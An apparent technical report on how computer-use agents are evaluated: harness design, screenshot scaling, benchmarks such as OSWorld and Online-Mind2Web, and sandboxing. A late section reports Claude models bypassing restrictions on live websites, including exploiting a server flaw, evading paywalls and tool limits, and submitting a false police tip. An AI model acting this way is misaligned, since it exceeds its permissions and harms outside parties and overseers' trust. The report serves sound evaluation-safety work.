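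Toolkits differ in how they let researchers combine these observations. CAMEL-AI's browser toolkit, for instance, can return a text snapshot of the whole page, a snapshot of only the visible part, or a screenshot in which the harness has marked the interactive elements. It can also add a written analysis of the screenshot that links visible content to the references, so some of the visual interpretation can happen before the agent chooses its next action.

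Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 look for accessibility faults, such as a button that people who use only a keyboard can't reach. They ran the agents in headless browsers with at most 25 actions, restored the same page and login before each task, and repeated every task three times. GPT-5.2 reported 82% of the selected keyboard faults when the prompt named both the control and the check to make, 39% when it named only the check, and 14% when it gave only the broad category "Keyboard".

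Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Each of these tasks gave credit for only one particular fault, so an agent that found a different, real fault on the same page got none. This was much less likely when the prompt named the control. But the agents also did poorly when the researchers asked for a full list of faults and gave credit for each one. For a specified keyboard check, GPT-5.2 found only 15% of the affected elements, and GPT-5.5 found 44%.

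The researchers then tried three ways of helping the agents:

| Help given | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra observations from a keyboard probe | GPT-5.2, listing keyboard navigation faults | 10% of affected elements found | 67% |
| 50 actions instead of 25 | GPT-5.5, listing all types of keyboard fault | 38% of affected elements found | 49% |
| Official explanation of the accessibility rule | GPT-5.5, reporting a fault in a named control | 94% of faults reported | 73% |

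The probe helped by far the most, and it also raised the share of reported elements that were correct from 47% to 88%. With 50 actions, GPT-5.5 found more faults but also made more false reports, and the share that were correct fell from 31% to 24%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty was collecting evidence and connecting it to the right elements. That seems reasonable, but the probe also did most of the task of finding keyboard faults by pressing Tab repeatedly, recording which elements it reached, and comparing them with the elements that looked operable. The result is better evidence that a harness can do much of an agent's work than that the agent could have done it with a clearer description of the page.

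### When browsing becomes programming

Four of Anthropic's commands are off by default. One uploads files, one runs JavaScript in the page, and two read the browser's logs. Anthropic keeps the first two off because they increase the harm that a malicious page could trick the model into doing. The logs give the model more text that the page controls, and some browser software can't supply them.

Scripts and logs can change what a task tests. Suppose an agent has to add up 400 orders that a shop's website displays on 20 pages. With the default commands, it has to read each page, click "Next" and keep a running total. The network log lists each request the page makes, with its address, status and timing. An agent that can read the log may find the address the page fetches its orders from, then write a short script that requests all 20 pages and adds up the totals. This is a useful skill, and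 an employer might prefer it to the slower method. But the task then tests programming and knowledge of how websites work, and the agent hardly uses the interface.

Scripts can also make a score unreliable. In OpenAI's parcel exercise, an agent with script access could set the state of the pickup details to open without clicking anything and pass the final check. An evaluator who allows scripts can usually get a more reliable result by checking a lasting outcome, such as the order saved on the server, though this still doesn't show whether the agent used the interface.

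Some developers have made code the main way for a model to control the browser. In the Hermes agent from Nous Research, each browser call contains a block of Python, with functions for controlling the browser already loaded. OpenAI describes a similar tool that lets the model write loops and conditions, inspect the DOM and request screenshots from the same script. Playwright offers both a command-line version and a set of structured tools. Its developers say the command-line version uses fewer tokens, because the structured tools' descriptions and page snapshots take up space in the context window.

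OpenAI advises developers to compare tool designs by task success, time to completion, number of model turns, recovery from unexpected states, and compliance with permission rules. The number of turns is a poor way to compare agents that write code with agents that don't, because one script can contain a loop of 200 clicks. Scripts distort the count even more than batching does. Limits on time or cost are probably fairer than limits on turns.

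## Desktop control by screenshots and coordinates

Desktop control lets evaluators test agents on photo editors, engineering programs and other software that a text-reading browser can't operate. But the agent has to find each control in a screenshot and give the coordinates to click, and both the model and the harness can introduce errors in this process.

### From screenshot to click

Suppose an agent is working in a photo editor on a screen 2560 pixels wide and 1440 high, and has to press a small "Save" icon. One step could go like this:

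1. The harness captures the screen and shrinks the image to 1280×720.
2. It sends the image to the model.
3. The model replies with an action and a position in the image, such as a left click at (412, 300).
4. The harness converts this to a position on the screen, (824, 600).
5. It moves the pointer there and clicks.
6. It waits for the program to react (half a second in the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*) and captures the screen again.

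The conversion in step 4 undoes the shrinking:

```
x_screen = x_model × (screen width ÷ image width)
y_screen = y_model × (screen height ÷ image height)
```

Both ratios are 2 here, so 412 becomes 824 and 300 becomes 600. Aiming errors also double, so if the model aims 5 pixels too far left in the image, the pointer lands 10 pixels too far left on the screen. A 16-pixel icon is 8 pixels wide in the image, so aiming 5 pixels to the left of its centre misses it. On a 4K screen (3840×2160) shrunk to the same size, the icon would be about 5 pixels wide in the image.

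A harness that skipped the conversion would click at (412, 300) on the screen, halfway between the icon and the top left corner. All its other clicks would also land halfway between their targets and that corner. A click meant for a large button near the corner might still hit it, so the agent could succeed at some tasks and fail at others for no obvious reason.

Subtler mistakes with image sizes are common. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) named full-resolution screenshots as the most common cause of poor click accuracy. Anthropic's service shrank oversized screenshots, so the model gave coordinates for a smaller image than the harness assumed. The August 2026 toolset rejects such screenshots with an error. Harnesses that use the earlier tool, as Inspect does for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock, still have to get the size right.

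The right size isn't always obvious. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a 1920×1080 screenshot sent to a model that accepts at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side. The image shrinks to 1456×819, rather than the 1568×882 a developer might expect, because there is also a limit on total area. With the wrong size in the formula, a click near the right edge would land about 130 pixels too far left. An evaluator who saw only the final score would probably blame the model for the failure.

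### What screenshots cost

Claude models process an image in blocks of 28×28 pixels, and each block counts as one token. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, the cost of an image is therefore its width divided by 28, rounded up, times its height divided by 28, rounded up. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, one screenshot costs:

| Image size | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
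| 1280×720 | 46 × 26 = 1,196 | $0.005 |
| 1920×1080 | 69 × 39 = 2,691 | $0.011 |
| 2560×1440 | 92 × 52 = 4,784 | $0.019 |

Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens, so a 2560×1440 screenshot just fits. The harness could send it without shrinking it, but it would use four times as many tokens as a 1280×720 image. Older models accept at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 tokens. Even for the newer models, Anthropic advises against display resolutions above 1920×1080.

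OpenAI calculates image tokens from blocks of 32×32 pixels. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 1024×1024 image, which has 1,024 blocks and, with a multiplier of 1.2, uses 1,229 tokens. By the same rule, a 1280×720 screenshot would use 1,104 tokens. OpenAI accepts up to 30,000 blocks per image, although some models and settings have lower limits. A 2560×1440 screenshot has only 3,600 blocks.

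One screenshot is cheap, but a model has no memory between requests, so the harness must resend the history with each one. If an agent takes 100 steps and the harness keeps every 1280×720 screenshot, the last request contains about 120,000 tokens of images. The 100 requests together contain about 6 million, which would cost $24 at Opus 5.5's full price. Sending only the latest screenshot each time would cost about $0.48. Caching reduces the difference, since Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently processed. Still, Anthropic estimates that screenshots can fill a 200,000-token context window in well under 100 steps.

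Harnesses therefore often delete old screenshots. For its earlier models, Anthropic suggested keeping the latest three and deleting older ones in batches of 25, because each deletion changes the history and invalidates part of the cache. It now advises against deleting screenshots for its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5. With these models, removing a screenshot invalidates all the reasoning the model produced after it. A harness can still delete the screenshot and continue, but the agent then loses that reasoning too.

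### Inspect's desktop

The desktop in Inspect runs in a container with Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux. It comes with Firefox, the code editor VS Code, a PDF reader (Xpdf), a simple paint program (Xpaint) and a calculator. Evaluators have to add other programs themselves, such as a spreadsheet program for testing an agent on office work.

The UK AI Security Institute lists ten actions for the `computer()` tool:

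- take a screenshot
- move the pointer, or report its position
- click with the left, right or middle button, or double-click
- drag to a position
- press a key or key combination, or type text

Inspect adapts its tool to each company's own desktop tool, so some models may have more options, such as scrolling. By default, an action times out after three minutes. Evaluators can require a person to approve certain actions, such as clicks.

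People can watch the desktop live through VNC, a system for viewing and controlling a remote screen. The link Inspect provides opens in view-only mode, but this is only a setting in the viewer. Someone who connects with a different program can move the mouse and disturb the run unless they turn on view-only mode there too. The connection also needs container networking, which gives the agent internet access unless the evaluator restricts it.

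By default, Inspect shows the model only the latest screenshot. This keeps runs cheap, but it means that some tasks partly test whether the model takes notes, which a person with several windows open wouldn't need to do. Suppose an agent has to add up the totals of three PDF invoices. When it opens the second invoice, the screenshot of the first disappears from its input. The limit applies only to images, so the agent still has the first total if it wrote it in its reply. Otherwise, it has to go back to the first invoice or guess.

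The default probably also makes missed clicks harder to notice. A missed click often leaves the screen unchanged, which is easiest to see by comparing the screenshots from before and after. With only one screenshot, the model has to rely on its own text to know what the screen looked like before the click. Evaluators can raise the limit with the `max_screenshots` option or remove it. A published score should be reported with this setting, especially for tasks that require carrying information between windows.

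### Anthropic's toolset and its batches

Anthropic's August 2026 desktop toolset has 17 commands. Besides screenshots, typing and the usual clicks, it includes triple clicks, scrolling, holding down a key and waiting for up to five minutes. The model can press and release the mouse button with separate commands, so it can drag along more complicated paths than a straight line. The command descriptions add about 4,500 tokens to a request.

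The `zoom` command captures part of the screen at full resolution, which makes small icons and text easier to read. If the model zooms in on the area around the "Save" icon from the earlier example, the icon is at least 16 pixels wide in the new image instead of 8. The model still has to give the click position in the coordinates of the full screenshot, so it has to convert the icon's position from the zoomed image. An evaluator can switch the command off, and in Anthropic's previous tool it was off by default. Two scores for the same model on small controls may therefore differ only because zoom was available in one run and not the other.

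With both companies' tools, the model can send several actions in one batch. OpenAI's computer tool returns them as an ordered list, which the harness carries out before sending back a screenshot. In Anthropic's toolset, taking a screenshot is a command, and the model usually puts one at the end of the batch. If it doesn't, the harness can attach a screenshot. As in the browser toolset, a failed action stops the rest of the batch.

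This rule doesn't catch a click on the wrong control, because an action fails only if the harness can't carry it out, for example when the position is outside the screen. Suppose the model plans to click the "Amount" field in a form, type 250, press Tab and type a date. If the click lands on the "Discount" field just above, the harness can still carry out all four actions and return "OK" for each. The form now has a discount of 250 and possibly a date in the amount field. The model can discover this only from the next screenshot, which comes after four actions instead of one.

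For this reason, Anthropic recommends batching actions that don't depend on what the screen shows in between, such as a series of keyboard shortcuts, but not when Claude is exploring an unfamiliar program. Evaluators can rule out these chains of errors by limiting Claude to one action per turn, but runs then take longer and reach any step limit sooner.

The harness can also break a batch by itself. The August 2026 version of the `key` command can include a repeat count. A harness written for the previous version might ignore this count and press Tab once instead of four times, and the model would then type into the wrong field.

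### How well agents aim

Agents have the most trouble with small targets, such as checkboxes, menu arrows and toolbar icons. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that had to click the label "UTF-8" but clicked "LF" next to it. Code editors often display these two labels, for the text encoding and the type of line ending, side by side. When the researchers asked the model what to inspect, it correctly named "UTF-8", so it only got the position wrong.

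Grounding benchmarks test only whether a model can locate a target on the screen. The model gets one screenshot and a short instruction, and answers with one position. It doesn't have to plan, and the task ends with that answer. The answer counts as correct if the position is inside a box that annotators drew around the target (*GUI-Libra*, 2026).

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), by Kaixin Li and colleagues, applies this test to professional software. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) lists 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and three operating systems. Of the 1,581 targets, 604 are icons and 977 are text. The screenshots average 3267×1727 pixels, according to *FocusUI* (2026), and the largest is 6016×3384. If a harness shrank the average screenshot to 1280 pixels wide, a 16-pixel icon would be about 6 pixels wide.

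Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI published results for three models in September 2026. *MHVF* (2026) and *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) give results for systems that examine parts of the screenshot more closely:

| Model | Help with looking closer | Targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cropping in stages | 87.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Model trained to crop and inspect | 81.2% |
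| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 76.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o as planner | Searching the screen in stages | 48.1% |

The Claude score comes from Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. With 1,581 targets, the sampling error on Astra's score is about ±1.3 points, too small to explain its lead. But GPT-5.5 with cropping beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol without it by 11 points, and the extra training in cropping raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by almost 12 points. Accuracy in locating targets therefore depends partly on the harness, or at least on what the harness lets the model view.

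Most of the benefit of cropping a screenshot seems to come from removing other places where the model might click, rather than from making small targets bigger. *AdaGround* (2026) found that cropping without enlarging raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 8.1 points, while enlarging the whole screenshot to four times its area raised it by only 0.4. On ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark with ordinary screens, the same cropping lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Cropping also removes the target's surroundings, such as the heading that shows which of two "Edit" buttons is the right one, and this seems to matter more when the targets are easy to see.

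Anthropic had no consistent success with two popular techniques, cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it. It found that putting the instruction before the screenshot in the request improves accuracy, because the model then processes the image with the instruction already in context.

### When the screen changes or misleads

A grounding benchmark uses a still picture, but a real screen can change while the model is processing the screenshot. If a notification pushes the page down by 40 pixels in that time, a click that was accurate for the screenshot lands 40 pixels too high. If the click hits "Delete", taking another screenshot won't undo it. OpenAI's sample code for the parcel page reduces this risk by checking the control's position just before clicking and stopping if it has moved. It can do this because the page is in a browser that the harness can query,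 whereas for most desktop programs the harness has only the pixels.

The agent can also misread values, such as confusing a 6 with an 8 in a small font, and then do everything else correctly with the wrong number. Such mistakes are hard to find in the trajectory because every action looks reasonable. The zoom command helps if the model uses it, but the model may not zoom in when the blurred number looks clear to it.

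Scrolling is unreliable because the same command can move the view by different amounts in different programs, or not at all if the pointer is over the wrong panel. If the view moves too far, the agent may skip several rows of a list without noticing. Anthropic suggests using the Page Down key when scrolling has no effect in a program. It recommends selecting individual spreadsheet cells with the separate commands for pressing and releasing the mouse button, along with modifier keys such as Shift. It warns that complex spreadsheet operations may still take several attempts.

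Some menus close as soon as the pointer leaves them or the agent clicks elsewhere, so the agent has to reopen them before it can choose anything. Others don't appear in the screenshot. If the harness captures only the contents of a browser window, it may miss a menu that the operating system draws on top. The agent clicks, sees no menu and clicks again, which may close the menu it had just opened. The agent can use the keyboard instead, but it first has to realise that there is a menu it can't see.

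### Testing one control at a time

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents handle individual parts of an interface, such as date pickers, sliders, menus and sortable lists. It has 2,910 short tasks on 97 types of component, most of them from three widely used libraries of ready-made web controls. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions, Claude Code built the pages, and a person completed every task twice to check that it worked, taking a median of two steps and an average of 4.8 seconds per task.

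In one task, the page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros and then press that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state, and the agent fails if it chooses the right filters without pressing "Apply" or filters one of the other tables.

In the strictest version of the test, the agent received only screenshots, gave coordinates, and had 20 steps with one action each. The pass rates were:

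| Model | Tasks passed from screenshots alone |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6% |

GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the same tasks when it also received the accessibility tree and could act on elements by reference, so most of its failures with screenshots alone did not come from misunderstanding the task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did worst, even though its developers trained it specifically to operate interfaces. It ran out of steps in 87% of the tasks.

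Some of the hardest tasks for agents were very easy for the person. Across all models and versions of the test, agents passed 24% of the tasks that involved resizing a table column, 38% of those with a movable divider between two panels, and 40% of those with a two-ended slider. A person does each of these in one or two movements. Guan and colleagues found that agents usually located the right slider but couldn't work out how far to drag it, so they overshot and then undershot until they ran out of steps. A person can watch the number change while dragging and stop at the right moment, but an agent that drags with a single command sees the number only after letting go. Separate commands for pressing and releasing the button would let the agent check the number partway through, but would use more steps.

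The researchers also sorted 8,864 failed runs from five models by their main cause. Some of these runs came from versions of the test with extra help for finding elements, so the shares don't describe screenshot control alone. About 20% were problems with setting a slider or similar control to the right value, and another 20% were menus, editors or selections that closed or disappeared before the agent had finished with them. In 12%, the agent didn't confirm its changes. Only 11% were failures to find or hit the right target, but when a language model labelled the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it classed 32% as failures of this kind. The importance of aim is uncertain because the two methods used different categories and different sets of models. In both analyses, though, most failures had other causes.

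Crowded pages made screenshot control harder. A moderate amount of unrelated content lowered the average pass rate by about 14 points, and tighter spacing had about the same effect. Tests on uncluttered pages therefore probably overestimate how well an agent would do in a real business program with hundreds of controls.

Guan and colleagues also built a set of 912 harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% of them from screenshots, and its successes took 67 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for a person. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of 2026, which may do much better. They used their own harness instead of the companies' desktop tools, and its screenshots didn't show the pointer. Both may have lowered the scores.

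### Why good aim isn't enough

An agent can fail a long task because of one control. Guan and colleagues calculate that if a task depends on five interactions and an agent gets each right 80% of the time, it completes all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), assuming the failures are independent. The same calculation with GPT-6 Astra's 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro gives 47% for a task with ten clicks. The 47% is too low for most work, because ordinary buttons are larger than the targets in that benchmark and an agent can try again after a miss.

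Besides clicking accurately, the agent has to choose the right control, use the controls in the right order, remember what it read and save the result. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 16 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how often a model hits on-screen targets. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of complete desktop tasks, its partial-credit score was only 7 points higher, at 72.6%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show how much of the 7-point gain came from better aim. But Astra rarely misses even tiny icons and still loses more than a quarter of the available credit, so it probably has problems other than aim.

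Checking the result of each click may matter more than a few extra percentage points of click accuracy. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without looking at the result. In a task with 20 clicks, an agent that hits 98% of its targets but never checks will complete all 20 about 67% of the time. An agent that hits 95% but notices every miss and tries once more will complete them about 95% of the time. This assumes that a missed click does no harm, which is true if it lands on blank space but not if it hits "Send" instead of "Save draft".

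## Virtual machines, copied websites and the live web

Evaluators can run agents in virtual machines, on copies of websites that the evaluators host themselves, or on the live web. Many tests combine these, for example by opening live pages inside a virtual machine. The live web is the most realistic of the three, but its pages change between runs, and an agent's mistakes there can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. For example, if an agent clicks "Send" by mistake on a real mail service, the message reaches its recipient, whereas in a mail program that exists only for the test, nobody receives it and the evaluator can wipe the machine.

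### Starting every run from the same state

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, files and programs. The evaluator sets up the machine once and saves an image of it. Every run then starts from a fresh copy of the image, so a file deleted in one run is there again in the next.

OSWorld, a desktop benchmark from April 2024, works this way:

1. The harness starts a virtual machine from the saved image.
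2. A set-up script copies in the task's files, opens the right programs and arranges them.
3. The agent works until it finishes or reaches its limit.
4. A scoring script checks what the agent left behind, such as a file or a setting.
5. The harness restores the image for the next task.

The set-up script has to work every time, which is hard to ensure. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that built the benchmark, describes a task in which the agent has to copy a picture to the cursor's position in a document. The script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, then presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor to the ninth line. If Writer is still loading, the key presses do nothing and the cursor stays on the first line. An agent could then put the picture at the cursor and still fail, because the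 scorer checks for it on the ninth line.

Timing also depended on the hardware. On Amazon's cloud, a new machine fetched the contents of its disk only as programs needed them, and LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time. XLANG Lab halved the disk image to 25 gigabytes, tuned the pauses between actions for each type of machine, and made the set-up script wait for each file to open before continuing. Before these changes, an agent could get a lower score because its evaluator had a slower computer.

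Resetting a virtual machine can't undo anything the agent did outside it. If the agent books a table on a real restaurant's website, restoring the machine's saved image removes the booking from the browser's history, but the restaurant still has the reservation.

### How OSWorld decayed

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 working hours checking OSWorld before its release. Over the next fifteen months, it still collected about 300 fault reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and others. Around ten people worked on the repairs for about two months, and the group released the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

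Some of the faults had been there from the start. For example, if an agent is told to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable, it isn't clear whether it should treat the task as done or report it as impossible.

Other faults appeared later because some browser tasks used live websites, which the saved image couldn't preserve. Airline and car rental sites changed their pages, and speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file, which one task needed. Reservation tasks stopped working when dates passed or venues became unavailable, so the repair team extended the booking period from four months to more than eight and replaced some venues. The team also moved the task files from Google Drive to Hugging Face, because Google Drive temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people requested the files.

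Where possible, the team changed the scoring scripts rather than the tasks, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. But some of the new scripts accept correct work that the old ones rejected, so part of any rise in scores since July 2025 may come from the new scripts. The team also marked tasks whose websites were likely to change again, so evaluators can report a second score that excludes those tasks.

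OSWorld had also split into many versions. According to XLANG Lab, most people who found a fault had little reason to report it. Some repaired the tasks in their own copies, and others changed tasks to get higher scores. Moving to cloud machines partly addressed this. The benchmark originally ran on the evaluator's own computer and could take more than ten hours. On Amazon's cloud, up to 50 machines can run at once and finish in minutes, and everyone can use the same type of machine. To appear on the verified leaderboard, developers now have to let the benchmark's maintainers run their agent.

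### Websites that the evaluator owns

A more thorough solution is to test agents on purpose-built websites instead of other people's. WebArena, the collection of test sites in which Chen, Dong and colleagues looked for accessibility faults, popularised this approach in 2023. Its developers built working sites from open-source software, including a forum similar to Reddit. In one task, the agent has to upvote the newest post in the forum's deep learning section. The newest post on the real Reddit could change while the agent was looking for it, but on the test forum it is the same in every run, so a scoring script can check for the vote.

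This works only if the evaluator resets the site as well as the agent's machine. Otherwise the second agent will find the post already upvoted, and on many forums it would remove the vote and fail the task by repeating the first agent's click.

Owning the copied site also lets the evaluator test unusual situations that a real shop won't create on request, such as a product selling out or a valid card being rejected. The agent can also complete a purchase without anyone paying for it or packing a parcel.

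*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) extended this idea to much longer jobs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The developers built and hosted 31 websites for them, including email, banking, team chat and visa application sites. They say they didn't use live sites because page layouts change, sites block automated visitors, and nobody can recreate the history of a live account.

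The last reason matters most for long tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an outdated company portal. It follows instructions in a PDF, finds the right amount among cluttered receipts, traces the order through an email account and a bank account, and looks up missing employee details in an earlier report. The dates, amounts and order numbers have to agree across all of these sources, except where the task includes a deliberate conflict. With real accounts, the evaluator would have to create months of matching emails and payments and restore them after every run.

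While the agent is working on the claim, a new email arrives and changes what it has to do. The harness can insert emails and chat messages during a run to test whether the agent keeps checking its messages and revises earlier decisions. If the message came after a fixed number of minutes, a fast agent might have already submitted the claim, while a slow one might not have opened the form. Sending the message when the agent reaches a certain point, such as opening the form, would make the test fairer.

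The claim also contains an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve from the records, so it has to ask the user. A simulated user answers, using only the facts that the developers gave it for the task. It is always available during the run and answers more consistently than real users, who may misunderstand the question or reply an hour later. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents often missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked.

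Copied sites take a lot of work to build, usually have fewer functions and less content than the originals, and become outdated as the originals change. They can also give the agent shortcuts that a real site wouldn't. OSWorld 2.0's developers checked for ways to earn credit by exploiting files, programming interfaces or browser storage instead of doing the task. They also publicly released the tasks, websites and trajectories, which lets others repeat the tests but means future models may have trained on this material.

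### Testing on the live web

The original Mind2Web benchmark used saved snapshots of real websites. A snapshot doesn't respond to clicks, so researchers could only check whether each step matched what a person had done. *Mind2Web-Live*, part of the *WebCanvas* framework from 2024, put 542 tasks back on the live web. Across these tasks, its scorer checks for 2,439 key states that an agent must reach, such as having applied a certain filter, and ignores page changes that don't affect them.

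Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web in 2025 because they suspected that published scores overstated what agents could do. The benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, covering areas such as shopping, travel and housing. A task is easy if human annotators needed at most 5 steps, medium if they needed 6 to 10, and hard if they needed 11 or more. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the benchmark, requires every agent to start on the site named in the task, because an agent that started from Google might find a different site where the task was much easier.

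The results were much worse than earlier claims suggested, and the researchers attributed the difference to weaknesses in the older benchmarks. Agent-E, a web agent that used GPT-4o, completed 28.0% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*. It completed 49.4% of the easy tasks, 26.6% of the medium ones and 6.8% of the hard ones, so a benchmark made mostly of short tasks would have given it a much higher score.

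It is hard to say how well current agents do. The best result that Steel.dev lists from HAL, a Princeton project that runs agent benchmarks independently, is 42.33%, for an agent called SeeAct using GPT-5. This score probably understates what agents could do in late 2026, because HAL has paused adding new models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page. With 300 tasks, the score's sampling error is about ±5.6 points. Other published scores are hard to compare with it because some developers had people judge the runs while others used a language model.

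### When the website causes the failure

On a live site, an agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. OSWorld's browser tasks had several such problems:

| Cause | Example | What happens in the run |
|---|---|---|
| The page has changed | speedtest.net removed its CSV export | The agent can't produce the file that the task requires |
| The site restricts some regions | NBA.com | The agent fails in one country and might succeed in another |
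| The site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out | Budget.com began using them | The agent can't reach the rental form |
| The site blocks automated browsers | Google and several shops | The agent gets a refusal instead of search results |

A scorer that checks only the final result records a failure in all four cases, which can lower an agent's score substantially. Online-Mind2Web has an average of 2.2 tasks per site, so if ten of its 136 sites blocked an agent completely, the agent would fail about 22 tasks and its highest possible score would fall by about 7 percentage points. Two evaluators could get different scores for the same agent because one ran it from a university and the other from a data centre.

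Websites often decide whether to block visitors partly by their internet address. Sites tend to suspect data-centre addresses because few ordinary customers browse from them, so moving a benchmark to the cloud can lead to more blocking. Some evaluators therefore use proxies, which pass the traffic through another computer. A residential proxy uses the address of a home internet connection, so the agent looks like a household customer.

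XLANG Lab added proxies for sites that blocked its machines and used a single fixed address for tasks with human verification. It replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, such as the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek.

Proxies can introduce new differences between runs, since a site may show different prices, languages or products to a visitor who seems to be in another city. They also bypass the site owner's decision to keep out automated visitors, which may violate the site's terms of use. Replacing the site avoids this problem but changes the task.

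An evaluator could instead leave blocked runs out of the score. This is fair if the site would have blocked any agent, but some agents cause the block, for example by reloading a page 30 times in a minute. Reporting the score both with and without the blocked runs would show how much they affect it.

### What agents have done to real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types:

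- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server in the first category belonged to a university, and that in another case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

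The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Claude filled in and submitted a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The tip included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

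Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. If the site had treated the tip as genuine, investigators could have spent weeks following it up before learning that a language model had written it.

Anthropic considers the cases' real-world impact minimal, and much less serious than that of earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests. That seems fair for the cases it describes, but Rijo points out that the company hasn't published the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The review was also still under way when the report came out.

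Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Evaluations can easily encourage this. If a task asks for a record that costs $20 to view, an agent that stops at the payment page gets no credit, while one that bypasses it may get full marks. A benchmark that includes such tasks should give credit for stopping.

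Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. In the meantime, it presumably can't run benchmarks like Online-Mind2Web internally.

### Cutting the connection

The simplest precaution is to give the agent no network connection. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this for any desktop task in Inspect that doesn't need a network. Evaluators do this by setting `network_mode: none` in the container's configuration. They can still use copied websites by running them on a private network with no route to the internet.

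Evaluators need to test the isolation, because configurations can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox before the run would probably have revealed the error. Checking each tool separately also helps, because some tools, such as Inspect's search tool, work from outside the sandbox.

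Some tests are deliberately connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests by default. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows access by default.

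If a task needs a few outside sites, the evaluator can use an allowlist, which permits connections to named addresses and blocks all others. Some search tools accept a list of domains, but this only filters search results, so if the agent also has a browser, the browser needs its own restriction.

A harness that enforces an allowlist has to check every redirect, not just the first address. Otherwise, if the list includes a link shortener, a short link can take the agent to a site that isn't on the list. Even a perfect allowlist doesn't make the permitted sites safe to use. An agent restricted to the 136 sites in Online-Mind2Web could still place an order or send a message on one of them.

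### Approving and watching actions

For actions with lasting effects, the evaluator can require a person's approval. The UK AI Security Institute gives an example policy for Inspect's desktop tool in which a person has to approve key presses and any action whose name ends in "_click", while everything else goes ahead automatically. If an agent tried to submit a form by clicking a button or pressing Enter, the harness would wait for the person's decision. The policy has gaps. Typing text needs no approval, and in some programs a line break in the typed text has the same effect as pressing Enter. Dragging a file into the bin probably needs no approval either, because the action's name, `left_click_drag`, doesn't end in "_click".

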